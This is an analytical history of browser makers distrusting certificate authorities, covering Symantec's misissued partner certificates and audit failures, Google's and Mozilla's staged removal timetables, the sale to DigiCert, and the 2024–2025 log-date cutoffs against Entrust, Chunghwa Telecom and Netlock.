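Symantec and Mozilla agreed that CrossCert had misissued 127 certificates, some more dangerous than others. Ayer counted 108 for the recent period and found that nine of them contained unchecked domain names, 15 in all. Anyone holding the private key to one of those nine could impersonate the sites it named. The other 99 contained an unchecked company name, which broke the rules but did not by itself let anyone impersonate another site.

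The 30,000 were all the working certificates that Symantec's four partners had approved. By Symantec's account, CrossCert had approved about 11,600 of them. Symantec undertook to recheck every one of these from the beginning because CrossCert's records were "materially deficient". In some cases CrossCert had not properly recorded its telephone checks, so nobody could confirm them. The other three partners, Certisign, Certsuperior and Certisur, had approved about 20,000. Symantec would review the paperwork for these and repeat the checks only where it found gaps.

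In March 2017, when Google proposed phasing out trust in Symantec's existing certificates, it wrote that the scope of misissuance had grown from 127 certificates to "at least 30,000". But nobody had shown that 30,000 certificates were wrong, or that most of them named the wrong owner. One reader asked in the same discussion what exactly was wrong with them.

Google's number is easier to defend for CrossCert than for the other partners. A browser cannot tell a certificate that CrossCert checked but failed to document from one it never checked, so distrusting both is reasonable. For the remaining 20,000 certificates, Symantec said it had found no comparable fault in the partners' work. Mozilla was unconvinced because Symantec was relying on the partners' own records, and the audits of some partners were poor. The number therefore counts the certificates in doubt and overstates how many were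 probably bad.

The doubt led to a dispute over revocation. Sleevi pointed out that the Baseline Requirements gave a CA 24 hours to revoke any certificate that it learned it had issued in breach of the rules. Steve Medin, Symantec's policy manager, refused to revoke all the partners' certificates. He argued that mass revocation would disrupt the organisations using them, and that CAs should reserve it for clear security risks. Sleevi asked whether Symantec thought it could ignore rules it disagreed with, and Gervase Markham of Mozilla repeated the question. Medin's concern for customers was reasonable, but the rules made no exception for it.

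### Why the audits missed it

CAs and their partners undergo WebTrust audits. Auditors give an unqualified opinion if they find nothing seriously wrong, and otherwise a qualified opinion that lists the exceptions. When asked how it had checked its partners' work, Symantec (2017) replied that it had relied on these audits. It had given partners training, manuals and software, and its systems automatically blocked some technical errors, but it did not review samples of the partners' checks itself. CrossCert alone shows three weaknesses in this arrangement.

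CrossCert had a clean audit from Ernst & Young's Korean office for the year to 30 June 2016. Medin argued that the auditors could not have found any of the 127 certificates, since CrossCert issued them all before June 2012 or after June 2016. This is true, but it does not explain why the audit missed CrossCert's poor records, which probably also affected certificates issued during the audited year.

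The auditors had also examined only 25 certificates from that year. If CrossCert issued 5,000 certificates in a year and 100 of them were bad, a random sample of 25 would miss every bad one about 60% of the time. A sample that small can show whether a company generally follows its procedures, but it is a weak test for occasional violations.

Finally, the audit did not cover every CA from which CrossCert could issue certificates. The published audit report listed three issuing CAs, but someone on Mozilla's forum counted 114 "test" certificates and found that 15 came from two other CAs. The auditors first told Symantec that CrossCert had not disclosed its full list of CAs. They later said that CrossCert had disclosed the list but, for budgetary reasons, had cut the number to be sampled. Symantec had not noticed the gap before its own investigation in 2017.

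According to *CA/Symantec Issues*, Mozilla's public list of charges, the other partners' audits should have worried Symantec earlier. Certsuperior's auditor reported poorly trained staff issuing certificates, an insecure network, unauthorised people with access to the issuing system, and a rulebook that nobody could read. Before 2016 Certsuperior had used an unlicensed auditor. Symantec gave Certsuperior 90 days to fix the faults, which it did, but Symantec did not examine the certificates Certsuperior had issued in the meantime. Certisur had never had an audit against the Baseline Requirements. Certisign's auditors put the wrong dates in their letter and applied an outdated version of the criteria.

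None of this affected Symantec's own audit results, which did not have to include adverse findings about partners. Before 2017, Symantec had also found that three of the four partners had issued EV certificates without the audit that EV requires. It rechecked the customers' details and found them correct, but it did not report the episode to Mozilla or add technical controls to block further cases.

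Symantec stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young's offices in Korea and Brazil, much as Mozilla had banned the firm's Hong Kong office over WoSign. A forum participant asked why Symantec had dismissed its own employees in 2015 but kept working with paying partners that had done worse. Symantec replied that partners paid for its products, not for the right to approve certificates, and did not answer the rest of the question.

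### Audit warnings that Mozilla had let pass

Some of Symantec's own audits had contained warnings. For the year to November 2015, its auditors reported the test certificates, unauthorised employees who could issue certificates, and a failure to review system logs. They also noted missing or invalid audits for three of five outside organisations that ran CAs under Symantec's GeoTrust brand.

Symantec sent these reports to Mozilla, which did not object. Mozilla later concluded that it would therefore not be reasonable to act on "the mere existence of these qualifications", and included them in its list only as background.

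Something similar had happened with GeoRoot, a programme that let large customers run their own CAs under Symantec's root certificates. Its five members were Intel, Aetna, UniCredit, Google and Apple. For two years in a row, Symantec's audits recorded that some members lacked proper audits. Symantec kept Mozilla partly informed, and Mozilla made no comment, although it understood that at least one other root program was pressing Symantec harder. Browser makers relied on audits to monitor Symantec, much as Symantec did to monitor its partners, and Mozilla did not follow up on the adverse findings it received.

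Symantec also divided its 2016 audit into two periods. The report on the first, which ended in mid-June, repeated many of the 2015 findings, while the report on the second was mostly clean. Mozilla suspected that Symantec had split the audit to avoid a bad report covering the whole year. Symantec said some faults had taken months to correct.

### Mozilla's list of charges

Markham (2017), in *Symantec Conclusions and Next Steps*, graded the charges on 21 April, the day after Symantec's deadline for comments.

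| Grade | Charge | Symantec's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Test certificates, 2009 to 2015 | Blamed a missed rule change, misuse of testing tools and careless approval |
| Major | Cross-signing the US government's CA network | Browsers ignored limits written into the certificates |
| Major | UniCredit's CA breaking the rules | Wanted to limit disruption to a customer; eventually revoked the CA |
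| Major | CrossCert's misissued certificates | Had relied on clean audits; stopped accepting the auditor's work |
| Major | Missing audits in the GeoRoot programme | Agreed that getting audits for two members took too long |
| Major | Defective audits of partners | Ordered repairs at Certsuperior and wider audits in future |
| Intermediate | Faults persisting into the 2016 audits | Some repairs took months |
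| Intermediate | A SHA-1 precertificate in February 2016, after the ban | Some customers could change the algorithm in a pending order; fixed |
| Minor | A certificate with a short, weak key that expired after the permitted date | The only technical way to keep a customer's service running |
| Minor | Misreading some email addresses used in domain checks | Fixed within a week; searched for abuse |
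| Minor | Five SHA-1 certificates in January 2016 | Customers had ordered them in 2015; reported the error itself |
| Minor | Signing SHA-1 certificates before getting permission, July 2016 | A new procedure did not clearly tell staff to stop before signing; never released the certificates |
| Informational | Adverse findings in the 2015 audits | Described its repairs; no further comment |

The five SHA-1 certificates resemble the orders that WoSign claimed had carried over from 2015. Symantec itself reported its error to the industry, which probably helps explain the low grade.

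The charge about the US government concerned a large network of CAs that had never qualified for Mozilla's root store. Symantec had cross-signed the network, which made the network's certificates valid in browsers, including those from unaudited CAs. Symantec had known of the problem since 2014 and had not told Mozilla. IdenTrust, another CA, had also cross-signed the network, and revoked its signature about a week after Mozilla raised the problem in February 2016. Symantec let its own signature expire that July. StartCom later used a similar cross-signature, from Certinomis, to get round its own exclusion.

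Symantec knew that UniCredit's CA lacked a proper audit. In July 2016, Symantec received an assessment that did not meet the standard. It told the bank to stop issuing certificates but let it keep the CA until the end of November. UniCredit issued another certificate in October, and Symantec then revoked the CA. Mozilla interpreted the rules as requiring Symantec to revoke the CA as soon as it withdrew the bank's permission to issue certificates.

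Markham dropped three charges for lack of evidence. A researcher had alleged that customers could view and control one another's certificates through an insecure Symantec interface, but Symantec could not reproduce the fault and Mozilla had no compelling evidence against Symantec's account. Markham also dropped a charge that Symantec had forgotten to recheck certificates from other, earlier partners. Symantec replied that those partners could not issue certificates for websites, and Mozilla had no evidence to the contrary.

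The third charge was that Symantec had left two intermediate CAs without proper audits. Markham dropped it after Symantec published more audit reports, but Sleevi objected that the reports were the wrong kind. Mozilla required an audit against the Baseline Requirements for any CA capable of issuing website certificates, even if its owner did not intend to issue them, and had recently enforced this rule against DigiCert. Markham restored the charge on 25 April. Symantec said technical limits prevented all but one of the CAs beneath these intermediates from issuing website certificates, and promised to cut the whole group off from browser trust on 24 May.

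Markham postponed any decision on a penalty until Symantec had proposed its own remedy, since Mozilla had given WoSign the same chance.

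## Symantec, 2017 to 2018: removing one of the largest authorities in stages

Google acted before Mozilla had finished considering the charges against Symantec. On 23 March 2017, Ryan Sleevi published a proposal for Chrome to stop trusting existing Symantec certificates in stages. *Final Decision by Google on Symantec* (Markham, 2017) later reprinted the proposal in full. According to the proposal, Symantec accounted for more than 30% of valid certificates in January 2015. Its share had since fallen, but Google did not say by how much.

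The figure was higher in Firefox's usage data, where Symantec's certificates accounted for 42% of the browser's certificate checks. Google warned that this significantly overstated the likely disruption. A busy site adds a check with every new connection but needs only one new certificate, and the busiest sites were more likely to renew automatically or to use certificates too short-lived for the proposal to affect. Many site owners would still have to act. Even in December 2017, a scan by the security company Rapid7 (2017) found more than seven million unexpired certificates under the Symantec, GeoTrust and RapidSSL names.

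Some of those owners could not easily switch to another CA. Symantec had acquired several of the first CAs, including Thawte, VeriSign and Equifax, and some old devices recognised their roots but not a competitor's.

### Google's first proposal

Under the March proposal, Chrome would accept new Symantec certificates only if they were valid for nine months or less, starting with Chrome 61. Chrome would also reject existing certificates if their total validity, the time between their start and end dates, exceeded a limit. That limit would be 33 months in Chrome 59 and fall by six months at a time until it reached nine months in Chrome 64, due in late January 2018. Google left the limit unchanged for the public release of Chrome 63 because many organisations freeze changes to their systems at the end of the year.

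Chrome would also stop showing the EV mark, the verified company name in the address bar, for at least a year. Google no longer believed that Symantec had checked those names properly.

Google's rule limited a certificate's total validity period, but its phrase "maximum age" could easily be read as a limit on the time since issue. SANS Internet Storm Center, a security news service, published a table based on this misreading. Under the actual rule, Chrome 59 would have refused a three-year certificate even if it had been issued the day before.

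The nine-month limit was meant to ensure that any more certificates Symantec misissued would expire within nine months. It was also meant to make Symantec easier to remove. Every site would have been due for a renewal within the same period anyway, so a harsher penalty from Google would have broken less.

Sleevi did not propose removing Symantec at once, as browser makers had done with DigiNotar. He explained that visitors would see errors on many sites until the owners reacted, and would get used to ignoring security warnings. He also said that if only one browser showed the errors, people would blame the browser.

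### Symantec's objections

Symantec called the proposal unexpected and irresponsible, and Google's claims about its past misissuance "exaggerated and misleading", in a statement quoted in CircleID's *Google to Distrust Symantec-Issued Certificates Amid Misuse*. It argued that Google had singled it out, although the January discovery involved several CAs and Symantec had since closed its partner programme, which other CAs had not done. It also said that the 127 certificates it admitted to misissuing caused "no consumer harm", as SC Magazine reported. It later said that customers expected "significant business disruption and additional expense", according to Tom's Hardware's *Symantec Responds To Google Distrusting Its Certificates*.

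Other CAs had issued some of the certificates found in January, but Google said it was responding to a pattern. In *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), the Chrome team wrote that the 2017 case followed the 2015 one and several years of other problems.

Nobody identified a victim to contradict Symantec's claim that it had caused no harm, but a certificate can be misissued without harming anyone. The SSL Store, which had long resold Symantec certificates, agreed that no real-world harm had occurred but did not think this excused Symantec. Its *Official* (2017) described Symantec as "the victim of its own mistakes" and said that the punishment could be called harsh, but that an example was necessary.

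Site owners had a better case, because they had done nothing to deserve this and many of their certificates were probably sound. The SSL Store, a reseller, pointed out in *There Are No Winners in the Google/Symantec Feud* that anyone who had paid for more than nine months might lose the rest of their money. A customer with an EV certificate would have to either keep an expensive certificate that looked like a cheap one or repeat the whole identity check with another CA. Böck (2017) also described the steps as very severe in *Google plans to distrust all current Symantec certificates*.

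### The outside operator

Google's next proposal addressed most of the owners' complaints. Sleevi published it on 19 May 2017, a week after Chrome staff had met Symantec, and Gervase Markham (2017) passed it on to Mozilla's forum. The proposal dropped the nine-month limit and the loss of the EV mark. Instead, one or more independent CAs, which Google called Managed CAs, would have to issue Symantec's certificates while Symantec rebuilt its own systems.

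Symantec's roots would cross-sign the operator's CAs, so that old devices went on accepting the new certificates. Unlike Certinomis's signature for StartCom, these would have the browser makers' approval, on several conditions:

- The operator had to have run roots trusted by Google's own operating systems for at least two years.
- Symantec could collect customers' documents but could take no part in checking them.
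- The operator could not delegate the domain checks to anyone else, as Symantec had done with CrossCert.
- Google would count any misissuance by the operator against both companies. The operator's other CAs would therefore suffer for its mistakes on Symantec's behalf.
- In the first year, audits could cover no more than 90 days each.

A new certificate could last 39 months, then the limit for all authorities, if the operator rechecked the customer. If the operator relied on Symantec's earlier checks, the limit was 13 months.

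For existing certificates, Google replaced the sliding limit with a fixed cutoff of 1 June 2016, the day compulsory logging had begun. Domain owners had a reasonable chance of discovering a bad certificate issued after that date. Nobody knew how many of the older certificates were bad, because Symantec had not had to log most of them. The logging requirement, a mild penalty imposed in 2015, thus made the later penalty more precise, since Chrome could reject the older, mostly unlogged certificates first and accept the rest for longer.

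### The final dates

Google settled the timetable on 27 July. The table sets the three versions side by side.

| | March 2017 | May 2017 | July 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing certificates | Chrome refuses those valid for more than 33 months, then lowers the limit to nine months by January 2018 | Chrome refuses those dated before June 2015 from 31 August 2017, and those dated before June 2016 from 18 January 2018 | Chrome 66 refuses those dated before June 2016 (17 April 2018); Chrome 70 refuses all from Symantec's old systems (23 October 2018) |
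| New certificates | Symantec issues them, for nine months at most | An outside operator issues them from 8 August 2017 | An outside operator issues them from 1 December 2017 |
| EV mark | Lost for at least a year | Kept | As in May |

Darin Fisher, writing for Chrome, explained why Google chose Chrome 66 for the first step. Chrome 62, due in October 2017, would not have given site owners enough notice, and Chrome 63 fell in December, during the year-end freezes. Chrome 64 was a strong candidate, but its test versions would have appeared over the holidays, and Google would have had to finalise Chrome 65 around the new year. Google reserved the right to move faster if new risks came to light.

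Symantec said the new operator would be ready by the handover date of 1 December. Google gave less explanation for October 2018, but Markham had suggested almost the same date, 1 November. By then most of the one-year certificates Symantec had issued before the handover would have expired.

Google opened the discussion to the public through the process it uses for changes to web features, and outsiders influenced the plan. But Google skipped the final approval that the process requires and made the last decision itself, as an ordinary product decision.

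### Mozilla gives way on the date

Markham had wanted to reject the older certificates on 1 December 2017, four and a half months before Chrome would. On 28 July he asked Mozilla's forum whether Firefox should act before Chrome. He allowed only a few days for answers because Symantec wanted fixed dates by the end of the month.

Alex Gaynor, a participant in the discussion, argued for the December date. He said that an organisation that froze its systems over Christmas could replace its certificates in the four months before that, and that a CA should not gain from the length of an inquiry. Jonathan Rudenberg added that Symantec could have started moving its customers in March, when Google first announced its intentions. Since it had not, he reasoned, it probably did not think the earlier dates would cause them much trouble. When someone recalled that DigiNotar's removal had not been a disaster,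 Jakob Bohm replied that DigiNotar had served one country.

J.C. Jones, a Mozilla engineer, agreed that December was feasible but recommended waiting for Chrome. He argued that Chrome's many users would face any bad certificates until April whatever Mozilla did, and that Mozilla would have to spend five months explaining why sites worked in Chrome and failed in Firefox. His argument holds for the web as a whole but is weaker for Firefox's own users, whom the earlier date would have protected.

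As a compromise, another participant suggested that Firefox stop showing the green padlock in December for sites using the older certificates but continue to load them. Mozilla could drop this penalty if Symantec logged every old certificate, and reimpose it if anyone produced an unlogged one. Markham's published decision did not adopt the idea.

Eric Mill accused Symantec of winning softer terms through "hardball tactics". He wrote that it had answered the forum late or not at all, and had gone to Google's executives to slow the process down. He also cited an email of about 11 July telling Symantec's customers that on 8 August Chrome might begin rejecting certificates issued before June 2016. Under Google's May plan, 8 August was the deadline for moving new certificates to an outside operator, and Chrome would not have started rejecting old ones until 31 August. Mill suspected that Symantec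 had frightened its customers on purpose to strengthen its bargaining position. The email was misleading, but he had no direct evidence of the motive, and he allowed that the company might have been disorganised.

On 1 August Markham announced that Mozilla would follow Google's dates to within a few weeks. He said this was "not the outcome we would have preferred", but that a common timetable was worth more than an earlier one. In the WoSign case, where a mistake would have affected far fewer sites, Mozilla had set its first cut-off a week before Google's. With Symantec it followed Google, whose browser had more users.

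### The sale to DigiCert

Markham also warned that a change of ownership would not reopen discussion of the dates. The next day, Symantec and DigiCert announced that DigiCert was buying the CA business. According to The SSL Store, DigiCert agreed to pay nearly $1 billion and give Symantec a 30% stake in DigiCert. PortSwigger's *Product-wide ban on Symantec certificates halted after major websites fail to act* gives the price as $950 million, says the deal closed in October 2017, and attributes it partly to the scrutiny of Symantec's certificates.

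Symantec had been collecting bids from CAs to run the temporary operation. By selling to DigiCert, it avoided building new systems and applying for trusted status again, and DigiCert became both the outside operator and the permanent owner. Mozilla (2018) confirmed in March that it was still committed to the plan after the purchase.

DigiCert took over issuing Symantec's certificates on 1 December 2017. Chrome 65 enforced the handover by rejecting certificates that Symantec's old systems issued after that date, according to *Symantec Legacy PKI*, published by Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. Google warned that site owners who replaced an old certificate with another from those systems before the handover would have to replace it again before Chrome 70. DigiCert's replacements were free, so the main burden on site owners was staff time.

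The sale removed a careless operator but made DigiCert, already a large CA, larger. DigiCert said it planned to spread customers over more intermediate CAs, so that browsers could block one without disrupting sites that relied on the others. It described this as an answer to the "too big to fail" problem with Symantec.

### Exemptions and conflicts of interest

Google and Apple were Symantec's customers while they were penalising it. Mozilla recorded them as the last two members of Symantec's GeoRoot programme. *Mozilla's Plan for Symantec Roots* (Markham, 2017) lists one CA run by Google under Symantec's roots and seven run by Apple. Without an exemption, Chrome 70 would have rejected certificates that Google had issued for its own sites.

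Both browser makers exempted the CAs that Google and Apple ran under Symantec roots. Markham argued that nobody had questioned how the two companies ran these CAs and that they could not switch suppliers within a year. Some of their products might be pinned, meaning that they accept only certificates under a Symantec root, and the companies would have to test a new supplier's certificates on large numbers of devices. He asked any other company in the same position to come forward.

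Peter Bowen objected that other companies also had products pinned to Symantec's roots. Those products could accept certificates from DigiCert's transitional CAs, because Symantec's roots had signed them. But unlike Google and Apple, these companies had to obtain and install new certificates by October 2018.

At least as written, the conditions applied equally to every CA. Chromium's *Symantec Certificates* required that Symantec had never controlled the CA's keys and that the CA had current and suitable audits. In 2016, when the same list exempted CAs from compulsory logging, Chromium removed one of Apple's CAs because its audit did not cover the Baseline Requirements. In early 2018, Chrome's list still had only six Apple CAs, while Mozilla's had seven, and Sleevi attributed the difference to the scope of the audits. But Google decided on its own exemption, and the best evidence that it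 deserved one is that Mozilla came to the same conclusion.

The exemptions had to be defined carefully. Sleevi explained that Chrome's list identified exempt CAs by their public keys because the audits covered the protection of a key, whereas any CA could use any name. This helped in December 2017, when DigiCert had to create extra certificates for customers whose devices recognised only particular Symantec roots. Chrome accepted them without new code because they contained a key already on the list.

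Mozilla planned to keep three GeoTrust roots in its public root store and add code to Firefox that rejected everything beneath them except the exempt CAs. David Illsley pointed out that other software copies the root store and might not copy the code. Such software could go on accepting old certificates that Firefox refused.

Google's other conflict was competitive, because it had set up its own root CA organisation, Google Trust Services, in January 2017, and a penalty for Symantec would weaken another CA. Google had limited scope to gain, since its CA then served the company and its parent, Alphabet, and did not sell to the public. Mozilla's position is a better reason to doubt this motive, since Mozilla had no certificate business and wanted the older certificates gone sooner than Google did. If any interest influenced Google's timetable, it was more likely Google's position as a Symantec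 customer, which would have made it lenient.

Apple and Microsoft stayed out of the public argument. Google wrote in March 2017 that it could not predict what Safari or Microsoft's Edge would do, because neither company announces trust changes in advance. Site owners therefore had to plan around only Chrome and Firefox. Apple published a plan in 2018. According to Wordfence's *Reminder* (2018), Apple's products already rejected some Symantec certificates by September, and Apple intended to reject the rest that autumn.

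### Who was still using the old certificates

In December 2017 Rapid7 found nearly 525,000 certificates that would fail at the first deadline. In early March 2018 Mozilla estimated that roughly 1% of the million most popular sites still used one. Mozilla (2018) reported in July that the share had fallen below 0.15%, or at most 1,500 sites, just before Firefox 60 came out on 9 May. Chrome 66 was released to the public three weeks before Firefox 60, so some site owners probably replaced their certificates only after visitors saw errors.

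The last step affected more sites. Mozilla found in July that 3.5% of the top million sites would fail. In August, when the test version of Firefox began rejecting all the old certificates, Wilson (2018) opened a public page for reports of broken sites, which came to include HSBC France and the telecoms company Orange. By 11 September DigiCert estimated that 1 to 2% of the top million still had to act (Rowley, 2018, *Majority of Companies Prepared for Upcoming Chrome 70 Distrust*). Four weeks later Mozilla's figure was still well over 1%, or more than 10,000 sites.

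Mozilla then moved the last step from Firefox 63 to Firefox 64, which came out in December 2018, although Markham had told Symantec in 2017 that Mozilla would "look dimly" on late requests to move the dates. Mozilla's *Delaying Further Symantec TLS Certificate Distrust*, published on 10 October 2018, suggested that the remaining owners either had not heard of the deadline or were waiting until the last moment.

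A forum participant had recommended this short delay a year earlier. He argued that because Firefox users update faster than Chrome users, Mozilla should release each step a few weeks after Google to avoid handling most of the complaints alone. He proposed Firefox 64 for the final step.

Google kept its date but phased in the change. Chrome 70 began rejecting the certificates for a small percentage of its users in October and extended this to everyone over several weeks. Site owners who had missed every warning would hear from a few visitors before the change reached all Chrome users.

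### Immunity, or time and a sale

Despite Symantec's size, browsers rejected every certificate from its old systems except those from the exempt CAs, and the company left the certificate business. Mozilla also refused in advance to reopen the dates for a new owner, the one concession a sale might have brought.

Symantec went on issuing trusted certificates for more than eight months after Google's first proposal, and DigiCert then took over without a break. DigiCert was therefore buying a working business with its customers still in place. WoSign and StartCom had no such period, because Mozilla and Google announced the cut-off date after it had passed, and they had little to sell by comparison.

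The difference in offences may explain why Symantec could keep issuing certificates, since Markham thought WoSign had lied and did not say the same of Symantec, but it does not explain the dates. Google's published reasons for choosing April 2018 concerned the time site owners needed, and it accepted that users would run some risk from unlogged certificates until then. A smaller CA with the same record would have had fewer customers to protect and so, most likely, an earlier deadline.

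Users were almost fully protected in the end, but it took 19 months from Google's first proposal to the release of Chrome 70. It is harder to assess how much the outcome punished Symantec. Its shareholders exchanged a business that browsers were about to reject for $950 million and a large share in the company that replaced it. Without the penalty, they might have received more or not sold at all.

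## Entrust, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock: removals for repeated compliance failures, 2024 to 2026

Six years after Chrome rejected the last of Symantec's certificates, Google stopped trusting new ones from Entrust, another of the older CAs. Google and Mozilla objected that Entrust kept breaking smaller rules and then broke the promises it made after each breach. They did not accuse it of hiding an acquisition, as WoSign had done, or of approving certificates for other people's domains, as Symantec had done. In 2025, Google penalised Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary, citing similar repeated failures.

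### A missing link in 26,668 certificates

At the time, an EV certificate had to contain a link to its CA's published rulebook. In March 2024, Ryan Dickson of Chrome's root program alerted Entrust to a problem, and Entrust found that it had left the link out of about 26,668 certificates, according to Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues* (2024). Entrust had misread how two overlapping sets of rules fitted together. The omission probably endangered nobody, since a browser doesn't need the link to check a site's identity.

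Entrust kept issuing the faulty certificates and did not start revoking the existing ones. It argued that the rules were ambiguous, that the fault had no effect on security and that mass revocation would hurt customers. It also proposed that the CA/Browser Forum drop the requirement. Entrust backed down after participants in Mozilla's forum objected strongly.

In its report on the delay, *Entrust* (van Brouwershaven, 2024), the company acknowledged that it should have revoked all the certificates within five days. By 1 May, eight weeks after it first publicly reported the fault, it had revoked 14,736 of them, or 55%. Symantec had also missed a revocation deadline for its customers' sake in 2017.

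Two more incidents that spring went similarly. Entrust had let customers configure the field that states a certificate's purpose, and so issued 1,176 certificates without the entry required for websites. By 1 May it had revoked only 26% of them, which it blamed on the workload from the first incident. It also issued 6,008 certificates that met the industry's rules but not its own rulebook, because a passage in the rulebook was in the wrong place. Entrust corrected the rulebook and declined to revoke the certificates. Its case for this was stronger than in the other incidents, because the replacements would have been nearly identical, but the rules made no exception for that.

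Entrust had made promises about late revocation before. In 2020 it used a hash algorithm that Mozilla's policy did not permit for certain keys, and at first planned to let the certificates expire. It eventually agreed to revoke them, and promised that in future it would notify customers within the revocation deadline or explain why it could not. Later it put the wrong jurisdiction in 322 EV certificates and missed the deadline again, listing eight customers that had resisted quick replacement. Ristić (2024) wrote in *Entrust in Trouble*, a newsletter on web encryption, that such faults are not serious when they happen once or twice and the CA handles them well.

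### Two reports and two decisions

In May 2024 Ben Wilson (2024), Mozilla's root store manager and not the Kathleen Wilson of the earlier cases, asked Entrust for a public report by 7 June setting out a credible path to restoring trust. Entrust submitted a report, then a revised version after criticism.

Google announced its decision on 27 June, before Mozilla had finished. Dickson (2024), in *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store*, grouped the failures under nine headings with 36 numbered references. The headings included rule violations, some of them "willful", late and incomplete incident reports, and a habit of blaming outside forces. He considered the revised report only "superficially improved" and thought its promises resembled earlier ones that had not led to the required improvements. "Willful" seems fair for at least the EV certificates, since Entrust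 kept issuing them after it knew about the fault.

Mozilla reached the same conclusion five weeks later. *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS* (Ben Wilson, 2024) says that Entrust's new commitments did not differ meaningfully from those it had made in 2020 and then broken. Wilson wanted commitments that outsiders could measure.

Todd Wilkinson, Entrust's chief executive, replied to Google on 1 July in *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (Wilkinson, 2024). He expressed disappointment, attributed the original errors to a misinterpretation and described the later ones as "non-security related". But he admitted that Entrust had given customers extensions the rules did not allow, and that its past commitments, "if fully implemented", could have helped to prevent the incidents. Unfulfilled commitments were Google's main complaint. Entrust had since moved its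 compliance staff into a larger department and set up boards to review technical changes. A week later, in *Restoring Trust* (Wilkinson, 2024), he said the company aimed to return to Chrome's root store, a possibility Dickson had left open.

### The cut-off by log date

Mozilla's cut-off for WoSign had relied on the notBefore date. For Entrust, Chrome relied on the date in the SCT, through a setting called SCTNotAfter. It works as follows:

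1. Google attaches a cut-off date to each of the CA's roots in Chrome's root store. For Entrust's roots this was the end of 11 November 2024.
2. When Chrome receives a certificate that leads to one of those roots, it finds the earliest SCT among those supplied with it.
3. If that SCT is dated on or before the cut-off, Chrome applies its usual checks and the site loads. If it is later, the visitor sees an error page.
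4. Once the last certificate logged before the cut-off has expired or been revoked, Google deletes the root.

If Entrust had signed a certificate in December 2024 with a notBefore date in October, Chrome would still have rejected it, because a log would have signed a December timestamp for it. Matt Palmer had proposed much the same use of log timestamps for WoSign in 2016.

A CA could still get around the cut-off if a log operator signed a false timestamp for it. David Adrian's *How to distrust a CA without any certificate errors* (2025) concedes that one complicit operator would be enough, because a certificate needs only one SCT from before the cut-off. Adrian knew of no such case. He suggested that browsers could respond by requiring every SCT to predate the cut-off, so several operators would have to collude.

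Existing customers had plenty of time to switch, because certificates could then last 398 days and one that Entrust issued on the last permitted day could work until mid-December 2025. Google told site owners that they could get a new Entrust certificate before the deadline, though this would only postpone the switch. If an attacker steals a CA's key, Google can instead set the cutoff date just before the theft, so that browsers reject the attacker's certificates but still accept earlier ones.

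Adrian explained why browser makers could not have treated Symantec this way. In 2017 the logs did not contain all of Symantec's certificates, and some would not expire for years, so browsers had to reject existing certificates as well as new ones. By 2024 nearly all certificates were logged, and they lasted about a year. Adrian wrote that neither the Entrust cut-off nor an earlier one for another CA, GLOBALTRUST, had caused unexpected error pages, and that a CA's size matters less than it once did.

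His argument about how the mechanism works is convincing, but nobody has yet used a cut-off on a CA as large as Symantec. Sectigo, which later bought Entrust's certificate business, counted just over half a million Entrust certificates of all kinds, while Rapid7 had found more than seven million under Symantec's brands. A cut-off spares existing sites whatever the CA's size, but the remaining CAs would still have to take on all of a very large CA's customers within one certificate lifetime, which is now much shorter than 398 days.

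The smooth transition also applied mainly to Chrome. Firefox used a notBefore cut-off of 30 November. In *The Entrust Distrust Will Be More Disruptive Than Intended*, Ayer (2024) called the cut-off's security value "virtually nonexistent" because Firefox did not yet require logging, so a CA could backdate a certificate and keep it out of the logs. Firefox had begun to require logging by the time Adrian wrote in March 2025, so a backdated certificate would now have to carry a log timestamp that exposes the backdating.

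Ayer was more worried about mail servers and other programs that copy Mozilla's list of roots. Most of the copies dropped the cut-off date, so some programs would keep trusting new Entrust certificates, while others would reject even the old ones. David Illsley had warned of a similar problem during the Symantec removal. Ayer advised owners of affected servers to replace their certificates before the deadline, although the browsers' plan was meant to make that unnecessary.

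Google's cut-off had other gaps. Since Chrome 127, an organisation can override it on its own machines by installing the CA's root there. Chrome on iPhones does not apply it, because Apple requires browsers there to use Apple's own certificate checks. Apple set its own cut-off for many Entrust roots at 15 November, according to DigiCert, a competitor of Entrust. Google, Apple and Mozilla therefore had different cut-off dates, all within three weeks of each other. In 2017, Mozilla had accepted a later date than it wanted to avoid a mismatch with Chrome. A mismatch caused site owners less trouble in 2024, since no browser was rejecting certificates already in use.

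### The end of Entrust's certificate business

When Mozilla announced its decision on 31 July 2024, Entrust had already arranged for another CA, SSL.com, to issue certificates for its customers. Entrust would check the applicants' identities, while SSL.com would check the domains, issue and revoke the certificates, and answer for any incidents. Ben Wilson supported the arrangement because it put responsibility on the company that held the trusted root.

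Entrust never regained browsers' trust, and on 29 January 2025 Entrust (2025) announced that it had sold its public certificate business to Sectigo, the CA formerly called Comodo. Entrust stopped issuing website certificates from its own roots on 11 March and finished transferring customers on 18 September. Sectigo (2025) reported that more than half a million certificates were moved. Entrust kept its other work, including private certificate systems for companies, which do not need browsers' approval. The terms of the sale were not disclosed, so outsiders cannot estimate what Entrust received for the business, as they could for Symantec from its published sale price.

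### Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock

On 30 May 2025 Google announced a cut-off of 31 July for certificates from Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, enforced from Chrome 139 by the same method. Site owners had two months' notice, compared with the four that Google first gave Entrust's customers. Google told them to look for several names in a certificate, including that of the Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet, so the penalty seems to have covered certificates issued in the government's name. The announcement included no exemption like the one Mozilla briefly gave the Dutch government in 2011.

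The Chrome Root Program's notice, *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2025), cited "patterns of concerning behavior observed over the past year" and a "loss of integrity". Google added in its public post that it had seen compliance failures, broken commitments to improve and no measurable progress. Neither text listed the incidents. Dickson had given references under each heading of the case against Entrust, so anyone could check the charges.

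Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* (2025), a commentary defending Google's decision, read the phrase about patterns as diplomatic language for systemic failure. It named three usual signs: a CA blames superficial causes, repeats old mistakes and does not deliver promised repairs. These signs describe Entrust well, but the commentary did not tie any of them to a particular incident at Chunghwa Telecom or Netlock. It therefore explains what Google probably meant but does not show that Google was right.

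### Value, risk and public incident reports

Under Google's test, a CA must "provide value to Chrome end users that exceeds the risk of their continued inclusion". The current policy measures value mainly by use: whether the CA is actively issuing certificates, how many valid ones appear on the web, and how often Chrome relies on them. The policy does not explain how to weigh value against risk. A heavily used CA presumably scores higher on value, so the test may allow it more faults than a small one.

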